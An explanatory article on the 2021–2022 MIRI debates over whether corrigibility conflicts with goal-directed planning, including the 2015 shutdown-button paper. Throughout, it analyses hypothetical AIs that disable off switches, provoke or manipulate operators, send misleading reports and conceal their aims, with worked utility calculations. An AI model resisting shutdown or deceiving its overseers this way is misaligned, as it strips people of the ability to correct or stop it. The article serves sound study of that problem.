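# Is corrigibility contrary to goal-directed reasoning? The debate in the 2021–2022 MIRI conversations, "AGI Ruin" and the replies

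## What was the dispute, and who took part in it?

In AI safety research, an AI is called corrigible if it lets its makers correct it, change it or shut it down without resisting or manipulating them, even when they made mistakes in building it. In late 2021 and the first half of 2022, a small group of researchers argued about whether a very capable AI could be corrigible. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, said that corrigibility is contrary to the kind of reasoning that makes an AI powerful. Richard Ngo, Rohin Shah, Paul Christiano, Steven Byrnes and others accepted parts of the argument and disputed other parts. Much of the debate took place in chatrooms, and MIRI published the logs nearly unedited, so definitions often appear late, during an argument about something else.

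### A wrong goal and an off switch

Suppose a health ministry asks a laboratory for an AI that will bring down malaria. The engineers give it the goal of reducing the number of cases that clinics record each month. The AI works out that the quickest way to do this is to get the clinics closed. The engineers notice, realise that they chose the wrong goal, and decide to switch the AI off.

An AI that picks its actions by their effect on the recorded number has a reason to stop the engineers from switching it off, because once it is off, the clinics will reopen and the number will rise. Its goal and this correct prediction are enough to give it that reason, without any fear of death or ill will towards the engineers.

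Decision theorists often model an agent as an expected utility maximiser, which gives each outcome a number (its utility) and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average. Suppose that hitting the target for recorded cases has utility 1 and missing it has utility 0. The target is hit with probability 0.9 if the AI keeps running and 0.1 if it is off. If the AI leaves the switch alone, the engineers will press it with probability 0.5. Leaving the switch alone then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, while disabling it has an expected utility of 0.9, so the maximiser disables it.

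The obvious fix is to reward the AI for shutting down. If a shutdown has a utility of 1, whatever the clinics record, the expected utility of leaving the switch alone rises to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.95. But frightening the engineers into pressing the switch now has a utility of 1, so the maximiser does that. MIRI's researchers had already looked for a way to avoid both failures in a 2015 paper.

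Staying switched on helps an AI achieve almost any goal, not only the one in the malaria example. Money, computing power and influence over whoever can switch it off help too. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that very different goals call for the same means.

In *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, a log from November 2021, Shah and Yudkowsky misunderstood each other over the word "corrigibility" before Yudkowsky explained what he had meant by it. He had invented the concept and picked the name from suggestions. He meant whatever motivations would keep a system from wanting to kill its makers after they had failed to build it exactly right. He listed several candidates, including accepting shutdown, having a low impact on the world, and making plans that people can abort, and noted that some might be less anti-natural than others. Soares added that an AI with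 exactly the right goal would not need any of this, and that corrigibility is for a civilisation that will not get the job right on its first try.

Soares also pointed out that good behaviour in a weak AI proves little, because different motives can produce the same behaviour. The AI might accept a correction because it is corrigible, because it shares its makers' aims, or because it calculates that refusing would get it shut down.

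### The claim as Yudkowsky first put it

The first published statement of the claim in this period was Yudkowsky's, in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, which came out in November 2021. The text is the transcript of a chat he held in early September with invited guests, nearly all anonymous. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is an AI that can learn and reason across as wide a range of subjects as a human can.

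He was listing reasons why people could not make an AI corrigible while it is weak and expect it to stay corrigible once it is strong. The last reason, which he called "the hardest part to explain", was that corrigibility is "anti-natural". He meant that it is incredibly hard to find any coherent way of planning that makes an AI willing to let somebody shut it off without also giving it an incentive to manipulate them into doing so. The malaria AI fails in these two ways, by resisting shutdown or by manipulating people into it. Later in the chat he told Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who hoped to constrain AIs by mathematical proof, that corrigibility "runs counter to convergence and indeed coherence".

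Yudkowsky offered an analogy in which a young AI is trained to expect that 2 + 2 = 5 in a few special contexts, then made far more intelligent without retraining. He predicted that it would very likely come to see that 2 + 2 = 4 follows from the axioms of arithmetic, because whatever made it good at arithmetic would generalize further than the trained exceptions. He expected the same of an AI trained to avoid manipulation that humans can detect. As it got better at modelling people and searching for effective actions, he thought, it would find manipulations that nobody had labelled.

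One of the anonymous guests objected that this depends on how deep the patch goes. The guest argued that an AI useful for complex problems would need either deep patches or a sound design from the start, and that its designers would surely notice early if it were trying to manipulate its own high-level goals. Yudkowsky replied that concealment is also a convergent strategy at high levels of intelligence.

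The analogy conveys his intuition well, but it assumes what was in dispute. The claim that 2 + 2 = 5 contradicts the axioms of arithmetic, whereas the other side doubted that letting someone switch you off contradicts anything in good planning.

### Consequentialism and coherence

Ngo and Yudkowsky, in *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty*, spent much of two long sessions on what Yudkowsky calls consequentialism, which is unrelated to the moral theory of the same name. In his sense, a consequentialist chooses actions or plans by their predicted results. He described the process as a search that takes the possible outputs, predicts what each would lead to, scores the results, and emits an output that scores high.

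The outward sign of consequentialism is that the same result keeps appearing from different starting points. A human placed in different environments keeps getting food, so something inside the human must be finding the movements that lead to food. Yudkowsky called a cat a baby consequentialist, although as far as he knew cats do not imagine plans. Evolution and a lifetime of catching and missing mice have adjusted parts throughout the cat's brain toward the same outcome. Ngo brought up the visual cortex, which recognises objects and does not seem to search for anything. Yudkowsky agreed, but remarked that no animal consists of a visual cortex alone. So on his account, an AI could be a consequentialist even if an engineer inspected every component and found none that held a goal.

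A related idea is coherence, which means that choices do not work against one another. Yudkowsky explained it with an example of incoherent trades. Suppose you trade five apples for an item on Monday, trade that item for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trade the oranges for four apples. You have lost one apple and gained nothing, and you could lose another the same way next week.

The loss shows that the trades don't reflect a consistent set of values. Let *a* be the worth of an apple to you and *o* the worth of an orange, and suppose the worth of a pile grows in proportion to its size. Trading five apples for two oranges makes sense only if 2*o* is at least 5*a*, and trading two oranges for four apples makes sense only if 4*a* is at least 2*o*. Together, these conditions require 4*a* to be at least 5*a*, which is impossible if *a* is positive. Mathematicians have proved in several theorems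 that, under certain conditions, someone who never trades in such circles can be described as maximising some expected utility.

Ngo asked how much of this depends on an agent thinking about utility functions. Yudkowsky replied that an agent might explicitly reflect on them at a later stage, but that before then, training it to do difficult things removes self-defeating habits, such as making trades that lose it apples. The resulting agent, he said, is an imperfect, limited version of the mathematical ideal, and is powerful to the extent that it resembles that ideal.

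In the November log, Soares connected this to corrigibility. He said that an agent that works hard towards a goal but lets others undo the work looks, on the surface, rather like a trader who treats an apple as worth two oranges and also as worth one orange.

### Why not build something weaker?

Yudkowsky objected to avoiding this difficulty by building only AIs too weak to resist anyone, because he expected dangerous AI to spread. He told Ngo that, in the best case, only a few groups would have AGI for between three months and two years. After that, too many others would have code that destroys the world when run with enough computing power. Someone would have to use the interval to prevent this. MIRI uses the term "pivotal act" for an action that stops anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Yudkowsky's stock example was building self-replicating nanomachines that melt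 all the world's GPUs, the chips on which companies train AI. He used the example to show how much power such an act requires, and said that he did not plan to do it and had something easier to align in mind.

Ngo proposed gentler candidates. An AI could research alignment, the problem of getting AIs to pursue what people want. It could monitor every AGI project well enough for the United States and China to work together without either suspecting the other of racing in secret. Or it could supply evidence alarming enough that the world's decision-makers would hold the technology back. Yudkowsky answered that alignment research is among the most dangerous things to ask of an AI, that governments would never accept monitoring strict enough to work, and that the last idea amounts to superhuman manipulation.

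The forecast can be separated from the claim about corrigibility. Someone who thinks modest AIs can get the world through the dangerous period may agree with everything Yudkowsky says about powerful planners and still worry much less. Soares suspected that Ngo held roughly this position.

### People and texts

Soares moderated the talks between Ngo and Yudkowsky and wrote some of the clearest statements of the MIRI view. The forum page for the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* lists Shah at DeepMind, Ngo at OpenAI (where he had recently moved) and Christiano at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The dates of the conversations below come from MIRI's index.

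| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early September 2021 | Yudkowsky's chat with anonymous guests |
| 5–12 September 2021 | Ngo and Yudkowsky talk on the 5th and 8th; Soares writes up the argument on the 12th |
| 14 September 2021 | Ngo questions how much "consequentialism" can predict |
| 14 September – 27 November 2021 | Christiano and Yudkowsky debate, mostly about how fast AI will progress |
| 25 September and 4 October 2021 | Ngo sets out his own view; he and Yudkowsky finish their exchange |
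| 6–14 November 2021 | Shah and Yudkowsky talk, about corrigibility mainly on the 6th and 7th |
| November 2021 | MIRI begins to publish the logs |
| 28 February 2022 | MIRI releases the last of them |
| 2 March 2022 | Participants answer readers' questions online |
| 5 June 2022 | Yudkowsky publishes "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" |
| June 2022 | Christiano publishes a long reply |

MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) announced the final logs and the question session together. Three months later, Yudkowsky (2022) restated the claim in *AGI ruin* as one item in a long list of reasons to expect disaster. Many readers first encountered the claim there.

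Yudkowsky asked readers of the first log not to report anything in it as his main argument, because he had fitted his answers to the doubts of the person asking. Consequentialism takes up so much of the discussion because Ngo was sceptical of it, whereas Yudkowsky saw it as closer to an obvious background fact.

### Impossible, absent or opposed

"Anti-natural" could mean that nobody can build a powerful AI that is also corrigible. It could mean only that such an AI will not be corrigible unless somebody deliberately makes it so. Or it could mean that corrigibility conflicts with whatever makes the AI effective, so that it is hard to keep the AI both effective and corrigible even for people who are trying.

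Yudkowsky repeatedly denied that corrigibility is impossible. In the chat with anonymous guests, he allowed that there could in principle be a superhuman designer of proteins and nanomachines that was corrigible enough not to want to improve itself further. He told Ngo that his model of intelligence rules out very little, and that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future you could build a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5. Soares wrote in his notes of 12 September that this covers "deferential" properties as well. In November, Ngo recalled that he would say "oh so you think X is impossible", and Yudkowsky would answer that all these things were possible and just really hard. Yudkowsky added that they are hard to do correctly on the first try, when a failed attempt kills you.

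Yudkowsky believed that corrigibility would be absent by default, and he wanted the words "by default" stated. When Ngo's summary described an AI's search process as "so general", Yudkowsky wanted to add them, and he changed "it'll be very hard to" to "I don't currently see how to". He wanted these changes because he thought survival might consist of doing hard things that don't happen by default. But many harmless properties are absent by default. A chess program doesn't speak French, and teaching it French wouldn't make it worse at chess. If corrigibility were like that, engineers could simply add it.

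Yudkowsky made a stronger claim on 12 September, writing that corrigibility is "moderately strongly contrary to and not just an orthogonal property" of something that generates powerful plans. As evidence, he cited a workshop where people spent several days inventing ever more complicated descriptions of a system that lets you shut it down and does not steer you into doing so. Every description failed. In November he told Shah that much of his suspicion came from MIRI's early work on problems of this kind. This is some evidence that the easy designs fail, but weaker evidence about why. The group may have failed because of something about effective planning itself or because its formal tools were too limited.

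The strong reading also predicts that if an AI is trained on safe tasks that humans can check, and then used for dangerous tasks far beyond them, its skill will carry over but its corrigibility will not. This prediction would not follow if corrigibility were merely absent. When Shah and Yudkowsky discussed this on 6 November, Shah said that he saw no particular reason for such an AI to be safe, and no huge reason for it to be unsafe either. He asked why Yudkowsky expected the bad outcome so strongly. Yudkowsky referred him back to the passage in the September log where Soares had compared a plan that works to a laser.

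## Why would a plan that works resist being stopped?

The laser passage comes at the end of a week of argument. Soares wrote it on 12 September 2021, after the first two sessions between Ngo and Yudkowsky, because he doubted that some of Yudkowsky's points had got across. Yudkowsky had mentioned lasers only in passing, and he had given the argument in pieces, among remarks about cats, time travel and the paint on cars. Put in order, it runs roughly like this:

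1. Some tasks are hard because very few courses of action would accomplish them, so whatever does the task has to pick actions by where they lead.
2. By default, training that produces a strong ability to do this produces a general one, which also works on problems outside the training.
3. Which actions lead to the result is a fact about the world. If people might interrupt the work, actions that head off the interruption lead to the result more often.
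4. So a plan that reliably reaches a difficult target will, by default, also get past people who try to stop it.

### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky thinks of hard problems in general as searches for a rare input whose result scores high. Designing a protein is an example. A protein is a chain of building blocks of twenty kinds, and there are about 10¹³⁰ possible chains of a hundred blocks, so a designer can't find one that does a particular job by trying chains at random.

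Yudkowsky used the same idea against Ngo's suggestion that following rules might come as naturally to a mind as pursuing results. He asked why, if so, a book of regulations is so much clumsier than a hunter-gatherer. Because the world is complicated, he argued, even a simple goal calls for complicated behaviour. A rule book that did as well as the hunter-gatherer would need an unmanageable number of entries of the form "if you observe this, do that", whereas someone who can predict the results of actions can work out the right one on the spot. Ngo agreed, and agreed that this makes consequentialism valuable. He apologised for stating his claim about rules far too generally, but still thought that obedience might serve as an AI's overall goal. Jaan Tallinn, who was reading along, commented that people prefer rule-followers anyway because they are easier to predict, and happily accept less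 competence in return.

Ngo had proposed AIs that understand the world much better than humans do but are much less "agentic", by which he roughly meant that they would lack large-scale motivations and the ability to pursue them for long. Yudkowsky compared this to a system that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones. Learning to drive red cars teaches steering, braking and a sense of distance, none of which depend on the car's colour. The system might refuse to drive blue cars, but it wouldn't lack the ability merely because it had never seen one. He thought that solving scientific problems and outmanoeuvring people overlap in a similar way, since humans do both with much the same brain and have no special piece of cortex for designing cars.

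Yudkowsky made a partial exception for mathematics. Suppose aliens offered an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the abc conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. He thought a shallow system with a huge memory and a lot of search might plausibly find the proof without understanding mathematics as deeply as humans do. Science worried him more because it needs hypotheses about the real world, and often experiments, and anyone who designs an experiment is already searching for a set-up with particular consequences.

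Ngo thought Yudkowsky might be making the opposite mistake, because we tend to lump human abilities together until we know how they work. Yudkowsky agreed that this happens. Someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears, he said, would assume that whatever can see can also hear. So the comparison with cars doesn't show how closely related any two skills are, and it is only about ability. An AI that can plan its way around a locked door can perhaps plan its way around an engineer, but it could have that ability and still be corrigible.

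### The time machine

To explain why an AI would use the ability, Yudkowsky described how his own idea of optimisation clicked into place while he was writing an unpublished story about time travel in a universe whose history has to be consistent. Events in the story must unfold so that the traveller goes back and sets those same events in motion. Nobody plots to kill the people who built the time machine, but they end up dead because they would not have let him go if they had lived.

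Yudkowsky later asked people to picture a paperclip maximiser, the standard example of an AI with a pointless goal, as a malfunctioning time machine. The machine has no beliefs or desires and emits whatever outputs will in fact lead to more paperclips. If an output would lead to nanomachines that kill the programmers, and to more paperclips afterwards, the machine may well emit it. The programmers' deaths would increase the number of paperclips even if nothing ever thought of killing them. This is what Yudkowsky meant by saying that the danger comes from the work itself, not from how it gets done.

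A real AI would be weaker than the time machine, which could pick winning lottery tickets. A superintelligence would have to rig the lottery. Yudkowsky claimed that a superintelligence won't overlook a strategy that we can see. If we notice that tricking the operators would yield more paperclips, we should expect it to get at least that many, by the same trick or a better one. In the readers' comments on Ngo and Yudkowsky's conversation, someone, apparently Yudkowsky himself, advises people to "understand the work before understanding the engines".

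The time machine is a good answer to the idea that a machine is safe if it wants nothing. It is less helpful for understanding real AI, because it is stipulated to work perfectly and its only target is paperclips. Ngo asked why gradient descent, the usual method of training a neural network through many small adjustments, would produce anything similar when other kinds of system might do equally well in training. Yudkowsky replied that it depends on how hard you optimise. A difficult problem contains many smaller ones, and training will often find one set of habits that works for all of them before it finds a separate trick for each. He suspected that the language models of the day would not reach that point, but said he could be wrong.

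### The laser

Soares thought a plan that reliably works is, in a sense, scary regardless of where it came from. His example was a plan for a start-up that would bring you wealth and acclaim. Unlike most such plans, it would succeed almost every time, whatever went wrong. It must therefore contain instructions for handling trouble, such as how to recognise a competitor, and perhaps how to find and exploit a rival's psychological weak points.

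He contrasted it with the plan you would get by asking GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, how to save the world. That plan would ignore circumstances and include impossible actions and steps that undo one another. Soares compared a plan that works to a laser, in which the light waves are in step, so the beam stays narrow over a long distance. He said that the steps of such a plan reinforce one another in the same way, and that this is what Yudkowsky means by consequentialism. In the circular trades of apples and oranges, the steps work against one another.

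In Soares's analogy, a beam of light aimed at a narrow, distant target has to be refocused if there is fog and redirected if there is a mirror in the way. People want a powerful AI's plans to include corrections like these, because otherwise the plans would fail at the first surprise. But shutting the AI down is like scattering the beam, and changing its goal is like putting up a mirror. People who want to be able to do either are therefore asking for a plan that corrects for every kind of interference except theirs, which Soares called a very unnatural sort of object.

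He expected someone to suggest that humans could keep re-evaluating the plan. He answered that an AI and a human replanning together are still following a plan in this sense, and that if the arrangement works, it probably has the same property. This seems too quick, because if the humans choose the target, their decision to stop is part of the steering, and a system that overrode it would miss the target.

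Soares added two qualifications. The mathematics of coherence doesn't determine which goal a plan aims at. And someone who really understood minds could build one whose plans always fail in one chosen respect, such as by letting people interfere, though he didn't think ordinary training would produce such a mind by default.

Yudkowsky's reply began "GOOD ANALOGY". In the same reply, he called corrigibility contrary to powerful planning and "not just an orthogonal property" of it. He also said he already knew why this was true, partly from the failed workshop designs, so his approval is weak evidence of how the analogy would seem to someone who doubted the claim.

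### Three plans for one job

An example with invented numbers shows how much of this depends on the goal. An AI has a task that succeeds 90% of the time if nobody interrupts, but the operators stop it 20% of the time. The AI could disable its off switch, but doing so would lower its chance of success by 5 percentage points. It could also send the operators a misleadingly positive report, which would cut the chance of a stop to 2% without this drawback.

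| Plan | Chance that nobody stops it | Chance of success if nobody does | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Disable the switch | 100% | 85% | 85% |
| Send the misleading report | 98% | 90% | 88.2% |

Disabling the switch gives a chance of success 13 percentage points higher than leaving it alone. Leaving it alone would be the better plan only if the operators stopped fewer than about one run in eighteen. The misleading report gives an even higher chance of success, so a search that ranks plans by that measure will choose it even if nothing in the search specifically favors deception.

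In this example, the goal is assumed to be the finished task and nothing else, so a run that the operators stop counts as a failure, even if they had an excellent reason to stop it. If they stopped only the runs that were about to cause harm, and the goal took harm into account, leaving the switch alone could easily be the better plan. The example also depends on the AI considering whether to tamper with the switch or with the operators' beliefs, which a narrow enough system might not do.

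### A planner that only answers hypothetical questions

Ngo wondered whether it would help if the AI only wrote plans for people to read. Yudkowsky asked how the AI would choose which plans to write. If the AI designs nanomachines, he said, it makes no obvious difference to safety whether it sends the DNA sequences directly to a laboratory or a human retypes them into an email. When Ngo asked why a planning system couldn't be non-consequentialist about the plans it outputs, Yudkowsky said that this was asking for "nonwet water". He argued that a plan is a path to some outcome, and that a plan leading to nothing anybody preferred would be no better than moving at random.

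Ngo then made his suggestion more precise by proposing to give the planner a hypothetical situation and a goal, and have it work out what would achieve the goal in that situation. He argued that this takes consequentialist reasoning, but that the planner isn't using its answer to get anything. He thought that an AI becomes a consequentialist only when it uses its problem-solving skills to choose actions that achieve its own goals.

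Yudkowsky accepted that this was coherent and would be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous. But he objected that training on hypothetical problems might not produce a system that cares only about hypothetical problems. A plan that would kill the operators in the imagined situation might also kill them in the real one. And anyone could feed the planner a description of the actual world. Soares pointed out that readers would still see a difference between describing a plan and carrying it out. Yudkowsky agreed, but said that the planner was "one line of outer shell command away" from being the frightening thing.

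In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo returned to AIs of this kind on 25 September, and Yudkowsky again objected that the planner becomes an agent once someone adds a switch that routes its outputs to a motor. This is a good reason to worry about who has access to the planner, but a weaker reason to think that it would harm a careful user who never adds the switch.

In the November log, Shah and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much such a user would gain. Shah argued that a written plan could cause extinction only if it was too complicated for the people carrying it out to realise where it was leading. A planner could therefore be more intelligent than an agent before it became lethal, and Shah thought there was a reasonable chance that this margin would be enough. Yudkowsky did not think the margin was a significant improvement if the plans were meant to be powerful enough for humans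 to save the world with them. He thought plans too weak to have inhumanly large consequences would be safe, but only because, like a rock, they could do so little.

Readers of the first log had trouble with the same point. One said that the argument against asking for plans that would succeed if people carried them out "still isn't reaching me somehow". Someone replied that any such request has to define success, and that the definition will leave out things people care about. Another reader distinguished two kinds of accident. The AI might hand over a booby trap that looks like a plan for nanomachines, or it might break out of its confinement while still working on the plan. Reading the plan carefully could help only with the booby trap.

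### Would you help the aliens?

On 7 November, Shah proposed a way to test whether the danger lies in the plan itself. He asked whether he or Yudkowsky, with suitably enhanced intelligence, would be unable to write a plan that helped an alien civilisation improve its world and remained open to the aliens' corrections. It seemed strange to say that they would be unable to. But if powerful plans are dangerous whatever their source, and corrigibility is contrary to powerful planning, Shah didn't see how Yudkowsky could avoid saying it.

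Soares answered that he could help the aliens but "wouldn't be motivated to." Yudkowsky gave the example of the Babyeaters, aliens from his fiction who eat their own children. He said he knew what it would mean to help them corrigibly and could do it if some being outside the universe paid him enough. Otherwise he wouldn't want to, because he would rather they stopped eating babies.

Shah asked why, if the danger requires a badly motivated planner, it is so hard to get a well-motivated one that takes a goal and writes a corrigible plan for reaching it. Soares replied that the hard part is aiming a powerful optimiser. He agreed that the problem would be mostly solved if there were a powerful optimiser that did nothing but produce plans for corrigibly attaining a given goal.

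Shah then withdrew his earlier reading of Yudkowsky. He had taken "the plan itself is dangerous" to mean that any workable plan for building nanosystems would be dangerous no matter who wrote it, which seemed obviously false if the author meant well. He now understood it to mean that being able to read the plan adds no safety, because a hostile superintelligence would choose a plan that convinced people and still killed them.

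That claim is more modest and more believable. A powerful plan can include a way for people to stop it, if the planner wants it to. But the example doesn't quite show that the planner could be corrigible. The bribed Yudkowsky accepts the aliens' corrections for the sake of the payment, and he would presumably resist if they tried to correct his desire for it. So the claim that corrigibility is anti-natural can still be defended, but only as a claim about what an AI ultimately wants, and someone still has to explain why training would make it want the wrong things.

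Shah pressed this point on 13 November. He said that whenever he asked why an AI would have a misaligned goal, he seemed to be told what a strong planner would do if it had one, which was circular. Yudkowsky later added a reply about training. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but they built Moon rockets without caring much about genetic fitness. Human ratings also contain systematic errors, so an AI that learned exactly what produces high ratings would learn that manipulating the raters produces them. These arguments are about how an AI gets its goals, and without them, or something like them, the laser argument gives no reason to expect disaster.

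### Ninety-nine per cent on the task

Ngo had raised a similar idea in September. He suggested that an AI's plans might have one part about the task and another about manipulating whoever carried them out, and that training could make the second part very small. Yudkowsky compared this to brewing a potion with a Good Part and a Bad Part and hoping to keep only the good. He said the AI wouldn't separate the two parts the way people do. For the paperclip time machine, making paperclips and deceiving the people next to it are both just outputs that lead to paperclips.

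Ngo agreed that the two parts were not fundamentally different and couldn't be separated, but he thought one might be much larger than the other. Moving and thinking are not fundamentally different kinds of action for a human either, yet evolution has produced a considerable split between them. So he asked whether people could get an AI to spend 99% of its time on the task itself and 1% on manipulating the humans who would carry out the plan.

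Yudkowsky replied that a system designing nanomachines while spending 1% of its time on how to kill its operators is lethal, and that the fraction would have to be so small that the system never finished the thought. This is hard to dispute, since 1% of a year is more than three and a half days. But Ngo had asked about manipulating operators, not killing them, and he wanted to know whether training could push the proportion down, not whether 1% was low enough. When Ngo summarised Yudkowsky as believing that "no training regime" would achieve the split, Yudkowsky narrowed the claim to the training methods that people would come up with first, in the few months or years before somebody else destroyed the world.

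Ngo also suggested letting the AI output only a short, high-level description of its plan. Yudkowsky replied that he could already write a perfectly safe program that prints an instruction telling Ngo to save the world. In his view, the danger depends on how hard the AI has to work to come up with the plan, and a short plan worth having may take a great deal of work.

In this exchange Ngo made his largest concession on the subject, agreeing that in the limit of advanced capabilities we can't say much about how an AI does its work and have to reason mainly from what the work is. But he was asking about systems just intelligent enough to make plans and do research beyond what humanity can manage. He later explained that Yudkowsky had seemed to be picturing AIs considerably more advanced than these, though he hadn't thought Yudkowsky was talking only about the limit.

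### How far can less agentic AI go?

Ngo began his case for the less advanced systems with human history. Our ancestors constantly had to work to survive in a harsh environment, and their societies rewarded people who gained power. Genes carry so little of what parents know that each child also had to learn about the world almost from scratch, which Ngo thought had made humans more agentic than they would otherwise have been. Evolution did very little to make us good at science. An AI trained mostly on scientific questions would be under the opposite pressures, so it might equal Einstein at science well before it was any good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but thought that people would overestimate the gap between the two skills until they understood what the skills have in common.

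One of Ngo's examples was an AI that learns to run experiments lasting a few hours or days. If left running for a month, it forgets what it is doing, because nobody trained it to remember for that long. Yudkowsky included limits of this kind among his tactics for reducing the danger, though he didn't think they would make a pivotal act safe. He also recalled that Transformer-XL, a language model, had been trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then handled about 4,000. The tenfold increase didn't surprise Ngo. He said a hundredfold increase would surprise him a little, while Yudkowsky said it wouldn't surprise him.

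Ngo thought the first systems above human level might still be far from ideal consequentialists. Humans certainly are, and how far depends on the culture they grow up in. Yudkowsky answered that the gap already starts to narrow among the most capable people. He cited John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped develop the theory of utility, as someone too reflective to be a mere specialist. A reader objected that von Neumann was terrified of dying, yet overate and drove so recklessly that he reportedly wrecked a car about once a year. One example doesn't settle the matter, but it does suggest that someone can be brilliant and still work against his own goals.

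Better evidence comes from tasks that turned out to need less general intelligence than people had expected. Ngo listed chess, Go, StarCraft and protein folding, and expected theorem-proving, programming and many kinds of scientific research to follow. He believed that memorising patterns and understanding lie on a continuum, though he said he had been closer to Yudkowsky's view before the GPT models appeared. Yudkowsky conceded that he could not have predicted that AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, would succeed in 2021 with so little general intelligence. When they discussed GPT-3 again in October, Yudkowsky allowed that its abilities were some evidence for a rival view of how AI would develop.

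By then, Ngo and Yudkowsky had already narrowed their disagreement. When they met on 14 September, Ngo said they both thought that a large amount of consequentialism was very dangerous, but he disputed how much this implied about the period before AIs with that much of it exist. Soares suggested that the crux was whether "non-scary cognition" could end the period of greatest risk, or at least last long enough for people to study it and learn to align what came next.

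Yudkowsky thought the answer might depend on whether designing nanomachines is a different kind of problem from predicting how proteins fold. If it wasn't, he said, people could perhaps design nanomachines safely with a successor to AlphaFold 2. He doubted this, but he was "pretty fine" with the idea of an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, before the world ended. Ngo also expected successes of that kind, so such successes can't show who was right about nanomachines.

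## What did the failed shutdown-button designs show?

Soares had conceded that someone who really understood minds could build a planner that works around every obstacle except its own makers. MIRI had already tried to describe such a planner on paper, in the simplest case it could think of, an AI with an off switch. Yudkowsky based much of his confidence on how those attempts turned out.

The best-known attempt at designing a shutdown button is *Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, who was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. MIRI sometimes dates the paper to 2014 because it announced the text in October of that year, in *New paper* (2014).

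### What the agent had to do

"Corrigibility" asked for an agent that accepts correction without deceiving or manipulating anyone, and preferably helps its programmers correct it. The agent should also repair any safety measure that breaks, or at least tell someone, and make sure that people can still correct it after it has modified itself or built new systems.

They rejected adding penalties for deception to whatever goal the agent already has, because an agent with a reason to mislead its programmers would look for ways to do so that the penalties don't cover. They compared this to fixing a toaster that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They wanted an agent that never has an incentive to deceive.

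To make this precise, they imagined an agent that acts once, sees whether the programmers press a shutdown button, and then acts again. It has a normal utility function, U_N, which is the programmers' first and possibly mistaken attempt to write down what they want. A separate function, U_S, rewards shutting down. The problem is to combine them into one function that gives the agent reason to do the following:

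1. Shut down if the programmers press the button.
2. Not prevent them from pressing it.
3. Not press it itself or cause anyone else to.
4. Build other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, maximise U_N.

### Zero, twelve and ten

The obvious combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose the task is worth 10 and the programmers will press the button half the time if the agent leaves it alone. The agent could disable the button or provoke the programmers into pressing it. Either would take some effort away from the task and reduce the task's value to 9.

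| Value of shutting down | Leave the button alone | Disable it | Provoke a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| 12 | 11 | 9 | 12 |
| Corrected to match the task | 10 | 9 | 9 |

If shutting down is worth 0 to the agent, it disables the button, and if shutting down is worth 12, it provokes a press. Soares and colleagues proved that these two failures of the malaria AI are general. An agent will take any given costly action that makes a press less likely if the value of shutting down is low enough, and any given one that makes a press more likely if the value is high enough.

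A fixed value in between can work for a while. If shutting down is worth *s*, leaving the button alone is worth 5 + *s*/2, which is more than the 9 from disabling it when *s* is above 8. Provoking a press is worth *s*, which is more than 5 + *s*/2 only when *s* is above 10. So the agent leaves the button alone if *s* is between 8 and 10. But if it finds a way of disabling the button that loses only 0.1 instead of 1, the lower limit rises to 9.8, and a cleverer agent will find ways that lose even less. The right value also changes as the work goes on. If a setback reduces the task's value to 4, an agent that gets 10 for shutting down will want somebody to press the button. If it wins the lottery and can do much more, it will want to protect itself.

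### Compensation for being switched off

Some years earlier, *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) had described someone sitting in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. This gives the AI a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong's suggested remedy was to make the AI indifferent to the explosion.

The 2015 version does this with a correction that the agent receives, on top of U_S, whenever somebody presses the button. If *a* is the agent's first action, the correction is:

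*f*(*a*) = E[U_N | no press; *a*] − E[U_S | press; *a*]

The first term is the score the agent could have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The second cancels out the score it expects from shutting down. Both depend on *a*, so the correction changes with the agent's prospects. In the bottom row of the table, provoking a press is worth only 9 because the effort reduces the value of the task, and therefore the correction.

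Soares and colleagues proved that this agent shuts down when it sees a press, since nothing it does afterwards can change the correction, and that until then it chooses exactly as a U_N maximiser certain that nobody will press the button. It won't give up any of the task's value to change the chance of a press. But it also ignores every consequence of a press, which leads to new failures.

### A crane, a coin and a bet

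Suppose the agent is starting a construction project and has to write the software that controls a crane. Making the crane stop safely on a shutdown command would lower the agent's utility by 0.1. Under U_S, a safe stop scores 0 and a crane that keeps swinging scores −1,000.

If the agent leaves out the stop command and nobody presses the button, it scores 10. If somebody presses it, the agent scores −1,000 for the crane, but the correction adds 10 − (−1,000) = 1,010, which brings the total back to 10. With the stop command, it scores 9.9 either way. It therefore leaves the command out, and would do so however bad the accident. For the same reason, it won't give up any points to repair a broken button.

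*Corrigibility* suggests this would be hard to fix, because its fourth and fifth requirements conflict. An agent that behaves exactly like a U_N maximiser until someone presses the button can't also give up some U_N to prepare for the press. Its makers also can't tell it to preserve the button no matter what, because it might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the aim as an AI that wants to keep the switch working but has no preference about whether anyone presses it.

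Now suppose the task is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. But it could build a mechanical arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected value of the task, given no press, is 10. The agent builds the arm, although the arm has no effect on the coin.

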